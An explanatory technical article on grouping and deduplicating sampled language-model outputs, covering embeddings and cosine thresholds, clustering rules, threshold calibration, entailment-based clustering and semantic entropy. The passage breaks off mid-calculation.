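# Grouping and Deduplicating Language-Model Outputs by Embeddings and Semantic Equivalence

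## Why sampled outputs are grouped before a few are shown

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities and appends it. Asking a model the same question a hundred times can therefore produce a hundred different texts. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens.

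A language model can quickly generate a hundred outputs, but a person who wants a plan, an idea or a reply can look at perhaps three or four, and many of the hundred are nearly the same. Software therefore sorts the outputs into groups, treats each group as one option and shows one member of it. Deciding which outputs are the same is difficult because two texts can match in wording, meaning, behaviour or consequences, and a match in one of these does not guarantee a match in the others.

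In an invented example, a database server's disk is nearly full, and software samples twelve plans for the administrator. Five archive old records, check the copy, then delete the originals. Two do the same without the check. Three add storage, one compresses the logs, and one deletes old records without archiving them. If the administrator reads three plans at random, all three will be archive-and-delete plans about one time in six, and the log-compression plan will be missing three times in four. Eric Drexler's open agency model gives a reason for offering several plans: generative models propose plans, critics help select among them, and other agents carry out the work, so proposing is separate from choosing and a person can still make the choice.

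### From many samples to a short list

Each sampled output that might be shown to the reader is a candidate. To compare candidates, software usually represents each one as an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that related texts usually lie close together. Software usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. A similarity of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Software can also ask a language model, called an LLM judge, whether two candidates are the same in a stated respect. It uses the comparisons to group the candidates into clusters, each treated as one option. It then picks a representative from each cluster to stand in for the rest, and the few representatives that the reader sees form the short list.

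Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, applied this sequence to chatbot replies and image captions. They sampled 100 candidates, embedded them and reduced them to ten using k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. Earlier work had represented each cluster by the member nearest its centre, but Ippolito and colleagues chose the member that the generating model rated most probable. They also discarded clusters with only one or two members, which often contained ungrammatical or otherwise poor text, and replaced them with second picks from larger clusters. On the server plans, that rule would remove both the reckless deletion and the log compression, which is one of several ways a short list can lose an option.

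Some methods pick a spread-out subset directly, without clustering. *StraTA* (2026), a method for training agents, embeds more strategies than it needs, starts from the most central one and keeps adding distant ones. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) scores whole sets. It scales each embedding by the quality of its text and favours sets whose embeddings span a large volume. Two near-copies span almost no volume because their embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

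Google had a version of the full sequence in a product by 2016. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach et al., 2016) describes a feature of the Inbox email app that offered three short replies to an incoming message. For each message, a neural network ranked candidates from a fixed list of common sentences. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the top of the raw ranking was "Yes, I'll be there", "Yes, I will be there" and "I'll be there". To remove such repeats, the engineers grouped the sentences by intent. They labelled a few examples for each of 100 clusters by hand, used an algorithm to extend the labels to sentences with shared phrases and find more clusters, and had human raters check the result. The software then went down the ranking and skipped any reply with the same intent as one it had already chosen.

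Even with clustering, refusals scored so low that they rarely reached the top three. Clustering could not fix this because it only removes redundant replies from those the model ranks highly. The engineers therefore added a rule that swapped in a negative reply when the leading suggestions included an acceptance and no refusal. When Google switched the diversity component off and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5 per cent in relative terms.

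### Why the samples repeat one another

Ordinary sampling draws each output independently, as *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* points out, so a second sample is no less likely to repeat an idea because the first contained it. Suppose a model produces an archive plan 60 per cent of the time and log compression 5 per cent of the time. Twelve draws will then contain about seven archive plans on average, with a 54 per cent chance of no log-compression plan.

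In practice, the probabilities are often lopsided enough that a model gives similar responses when sampled repeatedly on the same request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs in each pool of 50. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of pools. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, a range the paper gives only as a reference for the scale.

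In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same average similarity, 0.805, on 15 newer models, but they dispute what it means. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a format and a rough length even when their ideas differ. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The responses in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for these shared features, though much less than a comparison with unrelated texts would suggest.

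Their stronger evidence doesn't use embeddings. A language model read 750 responses with metaphors about time and recorded what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of them, or 80.5 per cent, so three responses drawn at random would all contain the river about half the time. The next most common were a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver, followed by many rare comparisons such as a glacier and a candle. Grouping works well here because the river needs only one place on the short list and the pool already contains alternatives. However, much of the variety comes from five models that tended to offer several metaphors per response, and among the 617 responses that gave only one, 85 per cent used the river. Embeddings also don't give a definite number of options. On twelve such topics, one clustering algorithm found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17 and a third 4 to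 23.

One-word answers avoid the dispute over similarity scores, since two words either match or do not. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95 per cent of the models' answers to the tree prompt, compared with 31 per cent of people's first answers in an older survey. Across the 20 categories with human figures, the most common answer made up an average of 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of people's. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the human sample was American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

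Training is part of the cause. A model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, then learns to follow instructions from a far smaller set of example answers, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Parikh tested an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at each stage. The share of its answers that matched the most common one rose from 23 to 54 per cent with fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards. Using a larger model does not help. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models write stories and measured how widely the settings, genres, characters and other features varied. Although larger models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones before instruction tuning, they wrote less varied ones afterwards, a pattern that the benchmark NoveltyBench had reported first.

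Newer models still tend to produce similar responses. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared releases from five open model families between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Differences among one model's own responses changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of those. Whether pooling candidates from several models adds new options depends at least partly on how difference is measured. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that the embedding distance between different providers' models fell across 68 models released since March 2023, from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distance between models fell, by 10 per cent, but when they compared responses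 sentence by sentence, the distance rose by almost as much.

Sampled plans repeat, just as sampled answers do. In an illustrative example from *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent was run eight times on the task of putting a spray bottle in a cabinet. Seven runs took the same six actions, and the eighth differed only in visiting the toilet instead of the dresser. Experiments on search agents give broader evidence that such repetition hurts results. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) describe four parallel runs that opened with almost the same query, retrieved the same wrong award number and all failed. When they drew sixteen opening queries and started runs from the four most different, the share of multi-step questions that at least one run solved rose by five to seven percentage points for every model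 but the smallest.

Simple ways of getting more varied outputs only partly work. Sampling more brings diminishing returns. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a first rerun raised the number of distinct strategies for 20 mathematics problems from 144 to 167, and a second raised it to 177. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0, with a sampling rule meant to keep the text coherent, and 61 per cent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Asking for originality can spread the embeddings apart without clearly adding ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of the embeddings more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas went from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain.

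### Three uses of the same clusters

A program that has grouped its candidate outputs can offer different options, choose the most common answer or estimate how uncertain the model is. The same clustering code may work for all three uses, but a grouping mistake has different consequences in each.

Cluster size hardly matters for a short list. Log compression belongs on the list even though only one of the twelve server plans proposes it. Voting, by contrast, shows the person only the answer from the largest cluster. Among the server plans, that is the checked archive, with five votes to three for added storage. Murali and colleagues list voting as a standard way to combine parallel runs, along with best-of-N selection, which scores every candidate and keeps the top one. Voting makes sense when one answer is correct and the wrong answers differ from one another, but it is a poor way to find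 out what else an administrator could do.

The third use treats the spread of candidates across clusters as a sign of uncertainty. If pᵢ is the share of candidates in cluster i, the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ is zero when every candidate falls in one cluster and grows as they spread out. Semantic entropy applies this idea to clusters of outputs that share a meaning. The five kinds of server plan have an entropy of 2.05 bits.

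If the software overlooks the missing check and puts all seven archive plans in one cluster, archiving still wins the vote, but the entropy drops to 1.55 bits, which somewhat understates the model's uncertainty. The short list is affected most. If the software picks the cluster's representative at random, there is a two-in-seven chance that the only archive plan the administrator sees is the version that deletes the originals without checking that the copy works. A clustering method that works well for voting may therefore be unsuitable for choosing which outputs to show.

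### Two kinds of error, and a score for them

A false merge puts two candidates in the same cluster although they differ in a way that matters, as when the checked and unchecked plans are grouped together. A false split puts two candidates in different clusters although they have no difference that matters. If two of the server plans propose the same extra storage in different words and both reach the short list, one place is wasted. Smart Reply's final list for the meeting request arguably contained a false split, since "Sure, I'll be there" and "Yes, I can" both accept the invitation. A reader can notice a false split by looking at the list, but can't detect a false merge that way.

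A difference is decision-relevant if it could change which option the person should choose or approve. The missing check surely qualifies, though it may take up only a few words of the plan.

Studies of similarity scores often report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank negative cases higher. Kannan and colleagues report 0.854 for the part of Smart Reply that predicted whether a message would get a reply from a phone. Given one message that got such a reply and one that did not, it ranked the first higher about 85 per cent of the time.

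For grouping, the cases are pairs of candidates. Twelve plans make 66 pairs, of which 14 join two plans of the same kind and 52 join plans of different kinds. AUROC measures how often a same-kind pair scores as more similar than a different-kind pair. Suppose a score rates all ten pairs of a checked and an unchecked archive plan as more similar than any same-kind pair, but gets every other comparison right. Its AUROC is still a respectable 0.81, even though it fails every time on the missing check.

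## Grouping by the distance between embeddings

Grouping by embeddings takes two steps. A trained model first scores the similarity of each pair of texts, and a rule then turns those scores into clusters. The same candidates can form two clusters or ten, depending on the model, threshold and rule.

### How training places related texts together

A neural network called a sentence encoder produces the embeddings. It computes a list of numbers for each token and then combines these lists into one, often by averaging. This combining step is called pooling. The resulting embedding has the same length however long the text is. The small, widely used encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers, and many larger encoders produce 768.

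Developers train an encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer. The training program takes a batch of pairs and compares each text with its own partner and with the partners of the other texts, which serve as examples of unrelated text. It then adjusts the network so that the true partner scores higher than the rest. In the usual version, called contrastive training, the program reduces this quantity:

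loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between a text and its partner, and the sum runs over the partner and all the unrelated texts. The constant τ is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature setting used in sampling. The loss is close to zero when the partner's score is much higher than the scores of the unrelated texts.

This procedure rewards shared topic because most of the unrelated texts in a batch are about something else. Suppose the text is "Archive the old records, check the copy, then delete the originals", and the competing texts concern a recipe, a football match and a tax form. An encoder can pick out the right partner by placing the sentence near other texts about databases, and the words about checking the copy hardly help. Developers can add harder examples that share a topic and differ in detail, but training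 does little to make the encoder separate texts by differences that the examples never test. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that after contrastive training, topical words dominate a sentence's embedding, and the embeddings of function words move toward those of the topical words. Lists of function words often include "not", "before" and "after", which can reverse an instruction.

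For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of matching coordinates add up to 24 and each embedding has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Software often rescales every embedding to length 1 first. The squared straight-line distance between two rescaled embeddings is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so ranking pairs from highest to lowest cosine gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest distance.

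### Four rules for turning scores into clusters

Three more plans for the full server disk are to archive old records and delete the originals (plan A), to add a disk and move the archive onto it (plan B), and to add a disk (plan C). If the similarities are 0.86 for A and B, 0.84 for B and C, and 0.62 for A and C, and the threshold for calling two plans the same is 0.80, then B counts as the same as both A and C, but A and C count as different from each other.

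Greedy seeding is the simplest rule. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) uses it to group sampled answers and names bidirectional entailment as an alternative. The first answer generated becomes a seed, and every remaining answer whose similarity to the seed reaches the threshold joins its cluster. The first answer still without a cluster becomes the next seed, and the process repeats until every answer has a cluster. The most frequent answer in each cluster represents it.

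For the three plans, the result depends on which one comes first. The rule gives {a, b} and {c} if it starts from a, {b, c} and {a} if it starts from c, and one cluster of all three if it starts from b. If the plans arrive in random order, each result is equally likely, so the number of options on the short list depends partly on chance. A useful check is to shuffle the order several times and see which plans stay together.

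Connected components remove the dependence on order. The software links every pair of plans at or above the threshold, and any two plans joined by a path of links share a cluster. Here a links to b and b links to c, so all three form one cluster even though a and c have a similarity of only 0.62, an effect called chaining. In greedy seeding, two plans that each have a similarity of 0.80 to the same seed must have a similarity of at least 0.28 to each other (2 × 0.80² − 1). A long chain has no such limit, so the plans at its ends can be entirely unrelated. Sampling more candidates can make the problem worse, because one new plan can join two clusters that were separate before.

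Average-linkage agglomerative clustering starts with each plan in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity between their members, and stops when no average reaches the threshold. It first merges a and b, at 0.86. The average similarity of c to that cluster is (0.62 + 0.84)/2 = 0.73, which is below 0.80, so the result is {a, b} and {c}. The order of the plans can affect the result only when there are ties. Averaging reduces chaining but doesn't rule it out. If a and c had a similarity of 0.77, the average would be 0.805 and all three plans would merge, even though a and c would still be below the threshold.

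Agglomerative clustering has other versions, which can produce different clusters. Single linkage uses the highest similarity between members of two clusters and reproduces the connected components. Complete linkage uses the lowest, so every pair in a cluster must pass the threshold. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply agglomerative clustering with a default threshold of 0.85 to repeated answers before a vote. Their example puts "$5M" and "$5,000,000" in one cluster, which is easier than deciding whether to group two long plans that share most of their steps.

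The k-means algorithm doesn't use the threshold and makes as many clusters as the user requests. With k = 2, the tightest division of the three plans is {a, b} and {c}, but the algorithm doesn't always find it. If the starting centres are a and b, then c joins b and no later step moves any plan, so the result is {a} and {b, c}. The fixed number of clusters is a more serious problem, because with k = 10 the algorithm splits a hundred near-copies into ten groups and merges thirty distinct plans into ten.

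A fixed number of clusters suits some purposes. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, compared ways of generating pools of 150 slogans, stories or unusual uses for objects. For each prompt, they used k-means to divide the outputs into a fixed number of regions, then measured how evenly each pool filled them. Holding the number constant made the pools comparable, whether or not the regions matched what a reader would call separate ideas.

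At any threshold, connected components produce the coarsest grouping of the three threshold rules. Every greedy or average-linkage cluster lies inside one connected component, since the average similarity between two clusters can't reach 0.80 unless at least one pair does. This makes connected components the riskiest of the three for a short list, where a false merge hides an option.

### The same threshold under different encoders

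A cosine of 0.80 has no fixed meaning. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to 0–1. People rated 24.5 per cent of the pairs 0.8 or higher. The table gives the share of pairs that each encoder scored 0.8 or higher, and the share of those pairs that people also rated 0.8 or higher. The last column gives the second share after a correction described below.

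| Encoder | Pairs scoring at least 0.8 | Accepted pairs that people rated at least 0.8 | The same, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

The encoders differ far less in how they rank pairs by similarity. Their rank correlations with the human ratings all lie between 0.81 and 0.87, and e5-base, which appears to perform very poorly at a threshold of 0.8, has the highest. The problem is mostly the scale of the cosine scores. For e5-base and gte-base, people gave pairs with a cosine near 0.8 an average rating of only about 0.2.

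Training settings explain part of this. Tacheny points out that e5 trains with a temperature τ of 0.01. Suppose a text scores 0.80 with its partner and 0.75 with one unrelated text. At τ = 0.01, the fraction inside the loss is already 0.993, so pushing the unrelated text further away would barely reduce the loss. At τ = 0.05, the fraction is only 0.73, so separating them further would still reduce the loss substantially. An encoder trained at a very low temperature can therefore rank texts well even though all its scores fall in a narrow range near the top.

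Software that reuses stored answers for similar questions has the same difficulty. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), random pairs of questions had an average similarity of about 0 with a MiniLM encoder and 0.69 to 0.76 with gte-base. The experiment used a threshold of 0.55 for MiniLM. With gte-base, nearly any two questions would have passed that threshold, and the software would have reused the stored answer to one for the other, so gte-base needed a threshold of 0.85.

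### Longer texts can score higher

Text length can shift similarity scores even when the encoder stays the same. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, and averaged the similarity over all pairs at each length. With a BGE encoder, the average rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150. A threshold of 0.60 would therefore reject a pair with the average score at ten words but accept one at 150, although the excerpts come from the same comments. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend.

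A longer excerpt also contains more material, so word count may not be the whole cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes much of the effect to pooling across changes of topic within a text. On this account, averaging over many different sentences makes the embeddings of different texts more alike. Yet *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* reports that repeating a document's text, which adds no new content, raised the similarities computed with a fine-tuned MiniLM encoder, even for documents that did not belong together. Length by itself therefore seems to matter for at least some encoders.

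By contrast, *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested 4,410 examples and found no single number in the embeddings that tracked relative length strongly enough to change the cosine much. The two results can both be true, because the summarization study compared texts with their own shorter versions, whereas Liu and Shu compared different people's comments. A small shift spread over many numbers can also change the cosine even when no single number tracks length strongly.

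Long texts can be easier to sort than short ones, despite their higher baseline. In *Examining Idea Screening Through Large Language Model-Based Similarity Detection*, Simic and Leible (2026) built a tool that combines embedding similarity, classification by a language model and human review. They calibrated its thresholds on two collections from a higher education institution, one of short idea submissions and one of long project proposals. The tool detected duplicates substantially more reliably among the proposals. Long texts give the encoder more information, but the proposals were also more structured, which may explain part of the difference. Near-duplicates remained difficult and needed human review.

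When sampled plans vary in length, a threshold that suits one-line plans may merge too many detailed ones. Liu and Shu address this in their measurements by comparing only texts of similar length. Grouping software can ask the model for plans in a common format, or set separate thresholds for short and long plans.

### Setting the threshold from labelled pairs

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to test it on pairs like those it will sort. People label pairs of real candidates as the same or different in the respect that matters. The developer counts the false merges and false splits that each possible threshold would cause, picks a threshold, and checks it on labelled pairs that weren't used to choose it. Similarly, in Azizi's method, a developer may tune the encoder and threshold on one set of questions but must then fix them before calibrating and testing on others.

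The best threshold depends on how harmful it is to join different outputs compared with separating matching ones. In a hypothetical example, people label 20 pairs as the same and 80 as different. A threshold of 0.75 joins 19 of the matching pairs and 16 of the different ones, while a threshold of 0.85 joins 14 of the matching pairs and 4 of the different ones.

| Threshold | False merges | False splits | Cost if a merge is three times as bad | Cost if a split is three times as bad |
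|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16 | 1 | 49 | 19 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 22 |

An administrator who fears losing the only safe plan should use 0.85. Someone choosing among slogans might prefer 0.75, because a missing variant matters less to them than a repetitive list.

Counting wrongly linked pairs can understate the errors in the final clusters. With connected components, a single wrong link between a cluster of five archive plans and a cluster of three storage plans merges the two clusters, which puts 15 pairs of different plans together. The developer should therefore test the threshold together with the grouping rule and inspect the finished clusters.

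Tacheny's calibration, which produced the last column of the encoder table, uses labelled pairs to map each encoder's scores onto the human rating scale without changing the embeddings. The simplest version fits an S-shaped curve, g(s) = 1/(1 + e^−(as+b)), to 5,749 rated pairs, choosing a and b separately for each encoder to minimise the squared error. A calibrated score of 0.8 then means roughly that people would rate the pair 0.8. Among new pairs from the same benchmark that scored at least 0.8 after calibration, people had rated 80 to 85 per cent at 0.8 or higher, whichever encoder was used.

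The calibrated scale depends on the human ratings used to fit it. When Tacheny applied the same curves to two other collections, in which people had rated how related two sentences were, the calibrated scores were too low for every encoder. The scores were still consistent across encoders, so changing the encoder caused less error than changing what people meant by "similar". A developer who wants to group plans by risk would therefore need pairs labelled for risk.

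Some developers have no labels for choosing a threshold. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) describes a search for reusable functions that tries 200 cosine-similarity thresholds for each encoder. It counts the pairs that pass each threshold and four further checks, then keeps the highest threshold that gives the maximum count. This adapts the threshold to each encoder's scale, but the result depends on how good the further checks are, and such checks may not exist for free-form plans.

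Changing the threshold cannot correct the order in which an encoder ranks pairs by similarity. Suppose an encoder gives a similarity of 0.95 to a checked and an unchecked archive plan, and 0.90 to two wordings of the checked plan. Any threshold low enough to group the two wordings also groups the two different plans. Calibration with Tacheny's curves does not fix this error, because the curves never reverse the order of two pairs.

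### Four thousand ideas and two hundred survivors

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used a fixed similarity threshold in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from human experts. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short seed ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. Each idea had a title, a problem, existing methods, a motivation, a proposed method and an experiment plan. They included the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and instructed the model to avoid repeating them. They then embedded the ideas with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and removed as duplicates those whose similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8, a threshold they had set by inspecting pairs. About 200 ideas per topic, or 5 per cent, remained.

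The number of new ideas per batch kept falling, and the running total levelled off. This is good evidence that, with this model and these instructions, generating more ideas soon stopped adding ones that the encoder placed far from the rest. Listing the earlier titles did not prevent this plateau, which is the important result for anyone hoping to find better ideas by sampling thousands more.

The percentage is easier to misread, because it depends on the size of the pool. Suppose any two ideas have a 1 in 200 chance of matching, independently of other pairs. A pool of 400 would then keep about 173 ideas, or 43 per cent, while a pool of 4,000 would keep about 200, or 5 per cent, even though the source is equally varied and 99.5 per cent of pairs are different in both cases. Real matches come in clumps, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a survival rate of 5 per cent does not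 mean that two randomly chosen ideas are likely to be the same. The figure also does not show that people would repeat themselves less, because Si and colleagues did not put thousands of human ideas through the same filter.

The filter also counts more duplicates than greedy seeding would, because it compares each idea with all earlier ones, including those already rejected. If plans a, b and c from the earlier example arrive in that order, b is too close to a and c is too close to b, so the filter keeps only a. Greedy seeding would keep c as the seed of a second cluster. In general, the filter keeps at least as many ideas as there are connected components. Given the same ideas in the same order, greedy seeding would have found at least as many clusters as the filter kept ideas, and possibly many more.

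Si and colleagues print examples that show how small a difference in score can decide whether two ideas count as duplicates. One idea is to break a question into nested parts, ask the model for its confidence in each and combine the answers. Its nearest neighbour is much the same and scores 0.81, so the rule treats them as duplicates. Two ideas inspired by quantum superposition score 0.77 and would count as separate, though both involve asking the model to consider several possibilities at once and deriving an uncertainty estimate from them. A threshold of 0.75 would have merged them. A third pair, at 0.70, shares only the general aim of measuring a model's confidence. These judgements look reasonable, but three pairs can't show how often the rule discards a distinct idea. Measuring that would take a larger sample of pairs labelled by people who know the field.

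Similarity scores can help organise and compare ideas as well as remove duplicates. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which agents built on the Gemini model generate, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. One of them, the Proximity agent, calculates how similar the hypotheses are and builds a graph from the results. The system uses this graph to cluster hypotheses, remove duplicates and show scientists a varied selection. It also uses the graph to arrange a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, where similar ones are more likely to be paired. These comparisons can help decide which of several close variants should represent the rest, which can't be determined from distance alone.

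The Proximity agent also takes the research goal into account, whereas the cosine similarity between two fixed embeddings is the same regardless of the goal. Two drugs that block the same protein may be duplicates for a scientist looking for a protein to target, but not for a doctor choosing which drug to test.

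## Grouping by shared meaning

Two texts can have nearly identical embeddings and still make different claims. Software can instead test whether two candidates mean the same thing as answers to the question. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar developed a version of this test in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answer. The same test can group candidates for a short list, although a reader's requirements for the clusters differ from those for measuring uncertainty.

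### Entailment in both directions

Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. "Ana owns a red bicycle" entails "Ana owns a bicycle", but the reverse does not hold. Bidirectional entailment means that two texts entail each other, given the question they answer, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do.

A small language model trained for natural language inference (NLI) can test whether two texts are equivalent. It labels a pair of texts "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, further trained on labelled sentence pairs. Their software runs the model on each pair in both directions and treats the texts as equivalent only if both labels are "entailment".

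The software also puts the question in front of each answer. "Paris" makes no claim by itself, so it cannot entail "The capital of France is Paris" unless it is read as a reply to "What is the capital of France?". The question can also separate answers that are nearly interchangeable in other contexts, though including it does not guarantee the right judgement. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford research group behind the method, describes software that treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to the question of which part of the body encephalitis inflames, though only "brain" is correct.

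### The greedy algorithm and its cost

The algorithm works like greedy seeding, but uses the entailment test instead of a similarity threshold. It takes the answers in order and compares each one with the first member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one.

If all n answers differ in meaning, the software must compare every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred. Each comparison needs two runs of the classifier. Answers that share a meaning reduce the number of comparisons because the software checks only one member of each cluster. Suppose ten answers form clusters of six, three and one, and the software stops at the first match. It makes 12 comparisons if the largest cluster starts first and the smallest last, and 22 if they start in the opposite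 order.

Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and found few clusters, from an average of 1.27 for correctly answered questions about a supplied passage to 3.89 for wrongly answered trivia questions. Each comparison took much less time than generating one token with the main model. OATML estimates that the whole method, including the extra samples, takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once. Comparing long plans will probably take more computation, because few are fully equivalent and most will start their own clusters.

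Checking only one member of each cluster relies on sameness of meaning being transitive, which means that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's judgements may not be transitive, because it makes mistakes and accepts some near matches. For example, it might match "brain" with "central nervous system", and "central nervous system" with "brain and spinal cord", but not "brain" with "brain and spinal cord". The clusters then depend on which answer comes first, as with plans A, B and C in greedy seeding.

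Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters can depend on the order of the answers, but they noticed no problem when they inspected the results. Most of their answers were short, and the matches were usually clear. Plans that share most of their steps would give the classifier many more borderline cases.

### Answers of unequal precision

The strict test can separate compatible answers when one is more precise than the other. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. The question asks whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for, and the five answers are "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". The two spellings of George VI entail each other, so they share a cluster. "Queen elizabeth ii" entails "queen elizabeth", but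 not the other way around, because there have been other queens of that name. The test therefore puts these two answers in separate clusters, which makes four clusters in total.

The vaguer answer probably refers to Elizabeth II as well, so many readers would call this a false split. But its wording could also fit the 1937 coronation of George VI, at which his wife, another Queen Elizabeth, was crowned too.

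Dates cause the same difficulty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The software put the year and the full date in different clusters, which made the model look uncertain although all three answers agreed. Farquhar and colleagues think the exact day was probably irrelevant here, but it could be essential in a question about a contract deadline.

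In some experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that avoids these splits. It counts two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule joins the two Elizabeths and the two forms of the date, but a vague answer can match two answers that contradict each other. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes the same effect in a rule that ignores missing parts of a date. Under that rule, "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other.

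The choice between the two rules matters even more for plans. A plan is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, but software can turn it into a description of what the administrator would do. "The administrator archives the old records, checks the copy and deletes the originals" entails "The administrator archives the old records and deletes the originals". The second description does not entail the first because it does not mention a check. The strict test therefore separates the two plans if the classifier judges the pair correctly. The looser rule merges them because one description entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

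The strict test is just as sensitive to harmless details. If one of two checked plans also tells the administrator to email the team afterwards, entailment fails in one direction and the plans go into separate clusters. Longer plans contain more such details, so the strict test may put nearly every plan in its own cluster. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem with generated biographies, which contain many claims and may agree on only some of them. They used a language model to break each biography into single claims. For each claim, they wrote questions that it would answer, then compared new answers to those questions.

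Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues keep answers that differ in precision in separate clusters and record a one-way link between them. For example, they treat "Queen Elizabeth" as a broad answer that includes "Queen Elizabeth II" but could also refer to other queens. They use the links to measure uncertainty. A short list could also use them to show the precise answer beneath the broad one, so that the two take up one place. Their clustering takes longer on large samples because, in the worst case, the computation grows with the cube of the number of answers, compared with the square for the greedy algorithm.

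### What semantic entropy measures

Kuhn and colleagues needed clusters because a model that gives different answers each time is more likely to be wrong, whereas one that gives the same answer in different words is not. Semantic entropy measures the spread of the answers over meanings:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the total probability of the answers in cluster c. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three separate answers is 0.94 nats. Grouping the two Paris answers into one cluster gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy for the natural logarithm and equals about 1.44 bits.

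Many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities of their answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also use a discrete version, which replaces P(c) with the share of samples in each cluster. For ten answers in clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the calculation is

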